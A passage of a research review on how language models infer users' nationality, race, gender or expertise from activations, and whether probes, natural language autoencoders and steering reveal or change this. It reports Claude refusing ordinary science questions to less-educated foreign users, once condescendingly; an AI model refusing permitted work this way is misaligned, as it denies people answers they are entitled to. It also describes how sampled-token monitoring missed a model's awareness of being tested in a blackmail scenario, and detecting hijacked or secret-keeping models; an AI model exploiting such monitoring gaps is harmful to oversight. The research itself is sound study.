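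NLA descriptions differ more sharply from one boundary token to the next. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether an NLA's description of the result contained the fourth word, here "queen". With activations from the words themselves, the description contained the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time in four models. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 54%. At the next token, which names the assistant, the descriptions didn't mention any of the four words in any model. At the newline after that, the fourth word reappeared only in Llama-3.3-70B, at a rate of 87%.

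A researcher who read only the token that names the assistant would have found nothing, although the information was readable one token earlier. The same could happen with a user's nationality.

### What averaging hides

Averaging turns a message of any length into one vector, which is convenient for training a probe. Its main drawback, described in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), is that it treats all tokens equally and so dilutes a signal that is active at only a few of them. Taking the maximum along each direction preserves such a signal but gives more influence to outliers. In the paper's tests on sentences, the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

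Some simple arithmetic shows when averaging helps. Suppose a signal of strength s appears at k of n tokens, and each token adds independent noise of size σ. The average has a signal of (k/n)s and noise of σ/√n, so

signal-to-noise ratio = (k/√n) × (s/σ)

A single token that carries the signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of s/σ. Averaging over all n tokens in a message improves on this only if more than √n of them carry the signal, which means more than ten in a message of 100 tokens. The real threshold is probably higher, because noise at neighbouring tokens is not independent.

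Bazzani and Mossing found both sides of this trade-off when they gave NLAs averages over windows of different widths. Descriptions mentioned a secret word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so the word became steadily harder to recover as the windows widened. In another test, Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, and descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this. Widening the windows improved recovery until they extended beyond the passage, then reduced it.

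A single mention of roubles may leave a brief nationality signal, while a lasting representation of the user as Russian should appear at many tokens. Averaging over tokens would pick up the lasting signal better than the brief one.

Using the last token or averaging over the text sometimes makes little difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but none of those gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Taking the maximum over tokens was worse in every case. However, the researchers had fitted their directions at the last token, and they point out that such directions do not transfer well to scoring every token.

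### Which readings can show that something came "before"?

To show that a model inferred a nationality before a cue, a researcher needs an activation from before the cue. Potes Velasco and colleagues' four readings per prompt meet this requirement, as do the descriptions of Russian that preceded "vodka". Bazzani and Mossing's result on native language shows that the information was present but not when it appeared, because they pooled descriptions from five random points in each essay.

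An average over the whole message cannot isolate what the model inferred before the cue because it includes tokens from after the cue. Tumurchuluun and colleagues' averages even included the answer they had added. Averaging only the tokens before the cue avoids this problem, but few studies do it. Jackson and colleagues averaged over everything the model wrote, so their 96.8% accuracy cannot be tied to a particular point in the text.

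Adding a question to the user's message can itself cause the model to make the inference. Chen and colleagues add one for their reading probes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses an infobox prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same objection. Cutting the message off before the cue and then adding the question doesn't solve this, because it only shows what the model can infer from the remaining words when asked.

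That leaves reading each token in turn, which has two difficulties. First, the probe has to work at every position. If a researcher trains it only on the last tokens of complete messages, a low score at the sixth word may mean that the probe doesn't work on activations from so early in a message.

Reading a probe at many tokens also creates many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly outputs "Russian" at 5% of tokens, and 40 tokens come before the cue. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A researcher who picked the first token at which the probe outputs "Russian" would then see an early inference in most messages, whoever wrote them. Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, which lowers this figure, but the researcher still has to run the same search on messages by people from elsewhere to measure the false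 alarm rate.

### Fifty random tokens

A probe can read every token with little compute, but an NLA needs much more. For Claude models, each NLA description takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. To test whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated, they therefore described 50 random tokens from its replies in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

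In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The NLA found awareness of being tested in fewer of these transcripts than a reader of the text did. The replies ran to several thousand tokens, and the remark took up only a small part of each, so the random sample of tokens could easily miss it.

If a fraction p of the tokens would give a positive description, the chance that n random tokens include at least one is

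P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of tokens that give a positive description | Chance with 50 tokens | Chance with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A ten-token remark makes up a third of 1% of a 3,000-token reply, so 50 random tokens would include part of it only about 15% of the time. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the NLA always mentions the signal when applied to the right token. If it did so half the time, a signal present at 1% of tokens would turn up in 22% of transcripts instead of 39%.

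In the blackmail case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the descriptions of the tokens next to the model's remark did not mention a test. They leave the reason open, but bad luck in sampling can't be the whole explanation, and a larger sample would not fix this kind of problem.

The first row of the table also gives false-alarm rates. If a verbaliser wrongly mentions the target at one token in a thousand, reading 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts that contain no signal, and reading 300 would flag about a quarter. If 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a real signal at 5% of their tokens, reading 50 tokens from each conversation would find about 92 of the real cases and flag about 480 of the others, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

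These figures hold only if every clean transcript has the same error rate. If the errors were concentrated in a few transcripts, far fewer would be flagged by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in their control group of 50 ordinary coding sessions, where the only two false alarms came from conversations about designing evaluations. For nationality, the equivalent would be a false alarm on a user who asks about Russian history.

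### Choosing tokens instead of sampling them

Some tokens are more likely than others to reveal the information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes every token in four sets of transcripts, for a total of about 4.7 million descriptions. Two sets contained attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, and the other two showed models lying or keeping a secret. Another model judged whether each description was about the relevant threat.

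The researchers then looked for a way to pick good tokens in advance. They tried 13 signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, its attention pattern and the size of its activations. They also tried a simple classifier that used only a token's place in the chat, such as the user's message, the template or the reply. The classifier ranked tokens better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and using it didn't require running the model.

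When choosing 5% of the tokens to describe, the simple classifier kept 95.8% to 100% of the success rate of describing every token on three of the four datasets. Success meant finding at least one relevant description. Random choice kept 59% to 100%. On the fourth dataset, where the evidence was spread across the conversation, the classifier kept 81%. Requiring three relevant descriptions made the results worse, with the figure for the secret-word models falling from 95.8% to 56.8%. This drop matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting a claim more when it recurs.

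The computed signals could also fail badly at small budgets. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were uncommon, the strongest single signal's top-ranked token never had a relevant description. That token often had unusually large activations, as the first token in the text does, and the activation at such tokens hardly depends on the content.

The classifier succeeded partly because each dataset put the threat in a predictable part of the chat. Clues to nationality can appear anywhere in a user's message, so the classifier's ranking may not work for nationality. A researcher would have to describe every token in some conversations by users of known nationality, train a new classifier on the results and test it on other users.

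Results from Blasi Núñez and colleagues are another reason to be careful about assuming that a token position that works well in one experiment will work well in another. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The tokens before the user's message were the most revealing, and those at the start of the assistant's turn were the least. Bazzani and Mossing had found the reverse for a similar set of models, with the secret appearing mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. Bazzani and Mossing used a different model and a different NLA, and described the activations themselves instead of differences between models. Any of these could explain the disagreement.

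Activations at the tokens before the user's message are identical for every user who gets the same system prompt, so they can't contain anything about the person who is writing. If a probe or a description of these activations gives "American" as the user's nationality, that answer is either the model's default or the default of the probe or description itself. Comparing it with a reading from the end of the message would show how much the user's words changed the estimate.

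Many chat messages are short enough for researchers to examine every token. The flat-hunter's message has about twenty tokens, and an NLA could describe each of them several times with less compute than one long transcript would take.

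## Does the hidden inference change the answer?

A model's hidden inference about a user sometimes changes its answer. In an experiment with film recommendations, hints about a user's race or age changed both the model's activations and the films it suggested, and editing the activations changed the suggestions again. In other experiments, information about people was readable in the activations but made no measurable difference to the answers. Several studies have found that answers vary with a user's country, but none has traced the variation to an inference inside the model.

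### Five films for two versions of a user

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. In the cued version, each of the user's five messages hinted at a group, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game. The neutral version replaced the hints with harmless filler and kept the same topics in the assistant's turns. Neither version named the group, and both ended with a request for five films.

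The researchers tested nine kinds of cue: three for race (Black, Asian and White), two for gender and four for age, from children to older adults. They ran 50 pairs for each kind through five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The study compared the two film lists in each pair in two ways. The first measured the difference in meaning between the films' plot summaries, which shows how much the list changed but not in which direction. The second took the share of films that GPT-4o linked to the group in question and subtracted the same share for the neutral list. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

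For the activations, they used the last token of the request and calculated

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

Each A is the activation at one layer, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If the activation for the bare request has length 50 and the two conversations' activations differ by a vector of length 10, s is 0.2. Dividing by the length of the bare request's activation puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale, so the researchers could average over several layers.

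They chose those layers by activation patching. At one layer at a time, they copied the last token's activation from the cued run into the neutral run and measured how far the probabilities for the first output token moved:

effect = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. A layer's effect is 1 if patching it fully reproduces the cued run's probabilities and 0 if patching it brings the model's probabilities no closer to them. For each model and cue, the ten layers with the largest effects were kept.

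The film lists changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and cue. The test was lenient, since a change on either measure counted, but chance alone would produce only about four significant changes. Black and child cues had an effect in all five models. White cues had no effect in any model, which fits the earlier finding that some models already treat an unidentified user as White.

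Where the films changed, s usually rose with the size of the change. For Black cues, its correlation across the models was 0.49 to 0.82 with the change in plot summaries and 0.72 to 0.85 with the change in the share of linked films. For child cues, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.71 and 0.48 to 0.80, respectively. The highest correlation, 0.87, was for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For White cues, none exceeded 0.34. The pattern mostly held when the researchers asked Llama for books or articles instead, but for female cues the correlation with the change in the share of linked items fell from 0.66 for films to 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

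Part of this correlation comes from where the researchers measured the activations. The model computes its first output token from the activation at the last token of the request, and the researchers had selected the layers that most affected that output. Two runs that lead to very different lists should therefore differ more at those layers, whatever caused the difference.

The correlation also doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's race. A conversation about Kwanzaa may lead to films about Black families because the subjects are similar. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. A follow-up test could add a user who says she is white and is preparing a school lesson on Kwanzaa. If her list changed as much as the original user's, the topic would be the more likely cause.

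### Two hints at once

Real users reveal several cues at once, so the researchers also combined cues in pairs, such as race with gender. The plot summaries then shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. If one cue shifted them by 0.20 and another by 0.10, the pair would shift them by about 0.19 to 0.22 rather than 0.30.

The activations came closer to adding up. The researchers approximated the change caused by both cues, v_AB, as a weighted sum of the changes caused by each:

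v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

If the two cues added exactly, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs, the weighted sum left an error about 35% the length of v_AB, compared with 56% when the researchers used only one of the two cues.

When v_A and v_B came from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue, the error rose to about 90%, so most of each vector was specific to one conversation. The single-cue conversations contained the same phrases as the combined one, and the vectors may have encoded those phrases as much as any general idea of a Black or female user.

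Yan and colleagues don't know why the films changed less than the activations would suggest. One possible reason is that each list has only five films, so once one cue has replaced three of them, a second cue has only two of the original films left to replace.

The effects of nationality cues measured one at a time can't simply be added. A missing article and a mention of roubles may together change an answer by much less than the sum of their separate effects.

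### Taking the signal out

To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers averaged the activation changes for each attribute, removed the part they shared with the other attribute in the conversation, and scaled the result to a direction v of length 1. They then edited the activations while three of the models wrote their lists:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

This multiplies the part along v by (1 − α). At α = 1, that part is removed. At higher values it points the opposite way, and at α = 5, the strongest setting, it is four times its original size. The strongest results therefore come from pushing the model well away from the cue, not just deleting it.

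In Qwen3-8B, this setting lowered the share of race-linked films by 0.128 when the conversation also contained age cues, or about two fewer such films in every three lists. Editing along a random direction changed the share by only 0.001, so the effect depended on the direction. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the edit did little harm to general ability.

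The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore demographics. Judged by plot summaries, editing the activations moved Qwen's lists up to 9.2 times as far from the cue as the instruction did. That ratio is large mainly because the instruction had so little effect (a shift of 0.006, compared with 0.055 for the edit). In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the films slightly towards the cue.

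Comparing plot summaries can overstate the edit's success, because any disturbance to the model changes the list of films. In Mistral, when race and gender cues appeared together, editing out race moved the plot summaries by 0.226, but the share of race-linked films did not fall at any edit strength. The share of films linked to the target attribute fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model, cue pair and target. In three of those seven, films linked to the other attribute were unaffected. The clearest success was removing gender in Mistral, where the share of gender-linked films fell by 0.169 and the share of race-linked films changed by 0.004. In Qwen, removing race also removed much of the effect of age.

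These edits are better evidence than the correlations that the models use v, since the conversation's text stayed the same while the films changed. They still don't show that the models used a belief about the user, because v may represent a topic associated with the group.

### Readable, with no visible effect

*It's How You Ask* compares writing style and names as possible signs of a user's gender. GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that women use more often on average, such as "maybe", "we" and "isn't it?", and the other avoided them. The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name.

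Requests written with the features associated with women led to simpler and less formal documents, and differences in the requests' length or complexity explained only part of this. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity or on the linguistic features of the answers. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B could often distinguish male names from female ones, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the name's gender but that this doesn't influence what it writes.

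That conclusion has two weaknesses. According to a footnote in *It's How You Ask*, results come from GPT-4 unless the text says otherwise, so it appears that GPT-4 was the model whose answers showed no effect, while the probe results come from Llama. The probe may also have learned to recognise the 20 names themselves, in which case its results wouldn't show whether the model connected those names with the user's gender.

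The study's activation patching result is also hard to interpret. Replacing activations at layer 0 changed the output about as much as replacing them at any other layer, even though probes could not detect the style at layer 0. The patching probably measured the effect of swapping in another prompt's words, and style is only part of that effect.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied an attribute that lies between a user's background and the answer: how expert the model takes the user to be. They averaged activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for beginners' sentences, and called the result e. The expertise score of a prompt is the length of its last activation along that direction:

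E = h · e / ‖e‖

They then asked two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Steering the models along the expertise direction e made their answers harder to read, as expected if they were writing for an expert. Remarks about race and gender changed the expertise score but mostly didn't change the reading level of the answers. Remarks about income, such as that the user was "low income", changed both.

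Some of the biases didn't follow familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users described as low-income, Hispanic or Black. One caption in the paper reports no significant differences by gender or race, which contradicts the main text unless the caption refers only to reading level.

In a second test, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Each of the 111 CVs had a name that suggested a race and gender. Steering along e could lower Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 25% or raise it to 75%, but without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. In Llama, expertise scores were often higher for rejected candidates, so e may not represent expertise in that model's hiring decisions.

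When such a test finds no effect, the effect may just be too small to detect. Suppose a steering vector raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, and changing a candidate's name moves the activation a fiftieth as far in the same direction. If the effect is proportional, the name would change the hiring rate by half a point, or about one decision in 200. A test with 111 CVs would miss that. Fuentes and Mueller show that the direction can influence decisions and that names shift activations along it, but the shift from a name may be too small to matter.

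Robbani separates three claims about Mistral-7B: that group differences are readable in its activations, that their arrangement matches reality, and that the model uses them. To test the second claim, he measured how differently pairs of American groups, such as young Democrats and older Republicans, had answered real surveys, and how far apart the same groups were in the model's activations. After correcting for having searched more than a thousand locations, he found that the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63, so in some parts of the model, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar activations.

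The model hardly used the hidden inference when it predicted survey answers. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the predictions moved about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of 0.37. In one example, the real answers of 18- to 29-year-olds and 50- to 64-year-olds differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's predictions for the two groups differed by 1.7.

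He also patched activations from one group's prompt into another's. The clearest effect was for combinations of race and political ideology, where the map was poor. Where the map was best, no single-layer effect remained significant after the statistical corrections. Six types of combination are too few to establish how map quality relates in general to the model's use of an attribute, but the results show that a location where an attribute is easy to read may be the wrong place to look for its influence.

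### Answers that differ by country

The clearest evidence of different treatment by country comes from older models that were told where the user was from. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the Claude Opus of early 2024 by putting a short user biography before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions.

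For highly educated users, country made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama. Claude was significantly less accurate for users from Iran than with no biography, but more accurate for users from China. Results were worse for users with little education. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy from less educated users from Iran or Russia. In one refusal, it told a user that a question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village".

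Claude gave the right answer to other users, so it had the knowledge. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, and people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a science question.

A dialect is a more natural cue. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including standard American and British. Native speakers rated the replies to the other eight varieties 19% worse for stereotyping and 15% worse for condescension than the replies to those two. The models were not told where the writers came from, so this is closer to an effect of inferred origin, but they may equally have reacted to the dialect itself, without connecting it to a place.

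More recent work suggests that a user's country may show more in the tone of an answer than in its quality. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B programming problems with a description of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. The models produced over 35,000 programs. About a third of the responses referred to nationality, and many opened with a greeting from the user's culture, although neither was relevant to the problem.

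With these descriptions, Gemini's programs were correct 1.5 percentage points less often on average, while GPT-OSS's were correct 3.4 to 5.7 points more often, depending on the description. GPT-OSS improved with every description, which suggests that adding any description helped. Comparing each nationality with a prompt that has no description therefore can't show the effect of nationality. Gupta and colleagues would need to compare the nationalities with one another.

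In real conversations, models' answers show only tiny differences by the user's region. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared advice on subjects such as law and government benefits across users' regions of birth and residence. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the test to measure the size of the differences. They added a question about salary, law, medicine, politics or benefits to the real conversations on which they had trained their probes, and compared the answers of three open models.

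Birth region and residence region were among the attributes with the largest differences. But across all attributes, significant salary differences between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. At most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no answers changed. Individual conversations, by contrast, could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

Most of that variation came from what people had talked about. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed tight budgets or job hunting got lower ones. For Gemma, two users from the same group who discussed the same topic got recommendations $1,494 apart on average. The average gap was $1,508 when only the group differed and $1,678 when only the topic differed.

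Topics can still create differences between countries even when the model infers nothing about the user. People in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often than others did, and the models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after conversations about pets. The link has no obvious explanation, but it leads to more medical referrals for users in some regions.

### Has anyone traced these differences to activations?

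Nobody has yet shown both that a model infers a user's nationality and that this inference makes an answer better or worse. Each study covers part of this process.

| Study | Source of the user's origin | Difference in the output | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Biography | Accuracy and refusals, mainly in Claude | None |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Dialect | Stereotyping and condescension | None |
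| Gupta and colleagues | Stated background | Greetings and references to nationality | None |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real conversations | Very small differences by region | Weak probes, not linked to the answers |
| Jackson and colleagues | Role given to the model | Few differences in wording | Nationality readable, but no intervention |
| Choi and colleagues | Self-description | A different country in an invented infobox | Strengthening a country's neurons changed the output |

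Choi and colleagues changed which country a model named, as did the experiment in which steering along a race direction moved guesses about a user's parents between Nigeria and France. These studies came closest to testing whether the hidden inference changes the answer, but they didn't test whether the user then got a less accurate answer, a refusal or worse advice. Khanuja and colleagues used country-related features to steer the culture in a model's text, not its inference about the user's culture.

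A practical obstacle is that the largest differences by country appeared in Claude, whose activations outside researchers can't read. Llama 3 8B, whose activations they can read, showed almost no difference by country among educated users. Native language may be a better place to start, because all three models in the 2024 study did significantly worse on questions about misconceptions when the biography described a non-native speaker.

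A direct test could combine these questions with the editing method of Yan and colleagues. Researchers would write each question in fluent English and again with a few missing articles, check that accuracy falls, and then remove a native-language direction from the activations. If accuracy recovered, but did not recover when they instead removed a direction for "text with errors", the inference about the writer probably caused the drop. The second removal is needed as a control because faulty sentences may simply be harder for a model to process.

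### Remove the signal or make it stronger?

If a hidden inference distorts answers, one remedy is to remove it, as Yan and colleagues tried to do. Telling the model not to use it is easier but unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this worked only for political questions.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, did the opposite and made a model more aware of race. They gave Llama 3 two kinds of prompt. In the explicit prompts, they asked whether it agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they only asked it to pair up the words.

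In the 70-billion-parameter model, safety training cut biased answers to explicit prompts from 50% to 8% but raised biased pairings from 64% to 91%. Random pairing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the safety-trained model made biased pairings only 38.5% of the time.

To find out why, they copied activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the safety-trained version leaned towards colour, while the version without that training treated both meanings as about equally likely. The researchers suggest that the trained model avoids racist answers only when it interprets a prompt as being about race, and that interpreting the words as colours doesn't trigger this behaviour.

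One experiment tested whether awareness that "black" and "white" were racial terms would reduce biased pairings. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the word-pairing prompts reduced biased pairings from 97% to 71%, and worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms brought the rate down to 42%. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence that awareness caused the drop, because the example answers also discussed discrimination and may have taught the model to avoid such pairings directly.

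These results fit with those of Yan and colleagues if a cue affects an answer in two ways. It can bring stereotyped content to mind, and it can make the model recognise that a sensitive attribute is involved and hold back. In a simple form,

change in the answer = s × (1 − g)

where s is the pull of the stereotype and g is the share of it that the model's caution suppresses. Suppose s is 0.4 and g is 0.2, so the answer changes by 0.32. Halving s reduces the change to 0.16. Leaving s alone and raising g to 0.8 reduces it to 0.08. But an edit that removed the model's recognition of race while leaving the association in place would set g to 0 and increase the change to 0.40.

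A request for films probably triggers little caution, so removing the cue's direction mainly reduces s. Safety training teaches models not to link "black" with "revolver", so raising awareness increases g. GPT-5's career advice fits the same account. The model mostly refused to choose a job for users who stated their gender, but its choices shifted when the only cue was a sport.

The account requires recognition and stereotyping to be at least partly separate inside the model. Shan and Mueller (2025) found evidence for this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They had Gemma-2-9B match names with a race or gender, which requires recognition, and match occupations with a race or gender, which can elicit stereotypes. In one case, removing selected sparse-autoencoder features reduced the skew in the occupation task by about 6%, while accuracy on names rose slightly. In a task that matched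 occupations with education levels, removing the features that contributed most to the answers made the bias worse.

No one has tried either remedy on an inferred nationality. Raising the model's awareness may also help less with nationality than with race, because it depends on safety training having made the model careful about the attribute. If training hasn't made a model careful about Colombians or Kazakhs, making it more aware of the user's nationality could strengthen the stereotype.

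### When adapting helps the user

Some of these adaptations are useful. Yan and colleagues point out that a child who asks for films should get films suitable for children, and that removing the age signal could remove this protection along with the stereotypes. Shan and Mueller's general rule is to reduce an attribute's influence only where it has no causal bearing on the task.

Under that rule, the flat-hunter's country of residence and citizenship should affect the answer, because they determine which documents a landlord or government office will ask for. Neither should affect whether a model explains nuclear power. Native language can affect the wording, since a non-native speaker may welcome shorter sentences, but it shouldn't make the content less accurate.

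Even a relevant attribute can do harm if the guess is wrong. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, G the benefit of adapting correctly and L the cost of adapting wrongly. Adapting is worthwhile if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

In the invented vodka example, the chance that the user spoke Russian was about 9%. Replying in Russian would make sense only if it helped a Russian speaker more than ten times as much as it harmed someone who didn't speak Russian, and the harm is very great when someone in distress can't read the reply.

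A model can often avoid relying on a guess. It can list the documents that everyone needs to rent a flat, say which others depend on citizenship, and ask the flat-hunter which country's passport they hold. If they reply "Kazakhstan", the model can adapt its answer to a fact that they chose to share and can correct.
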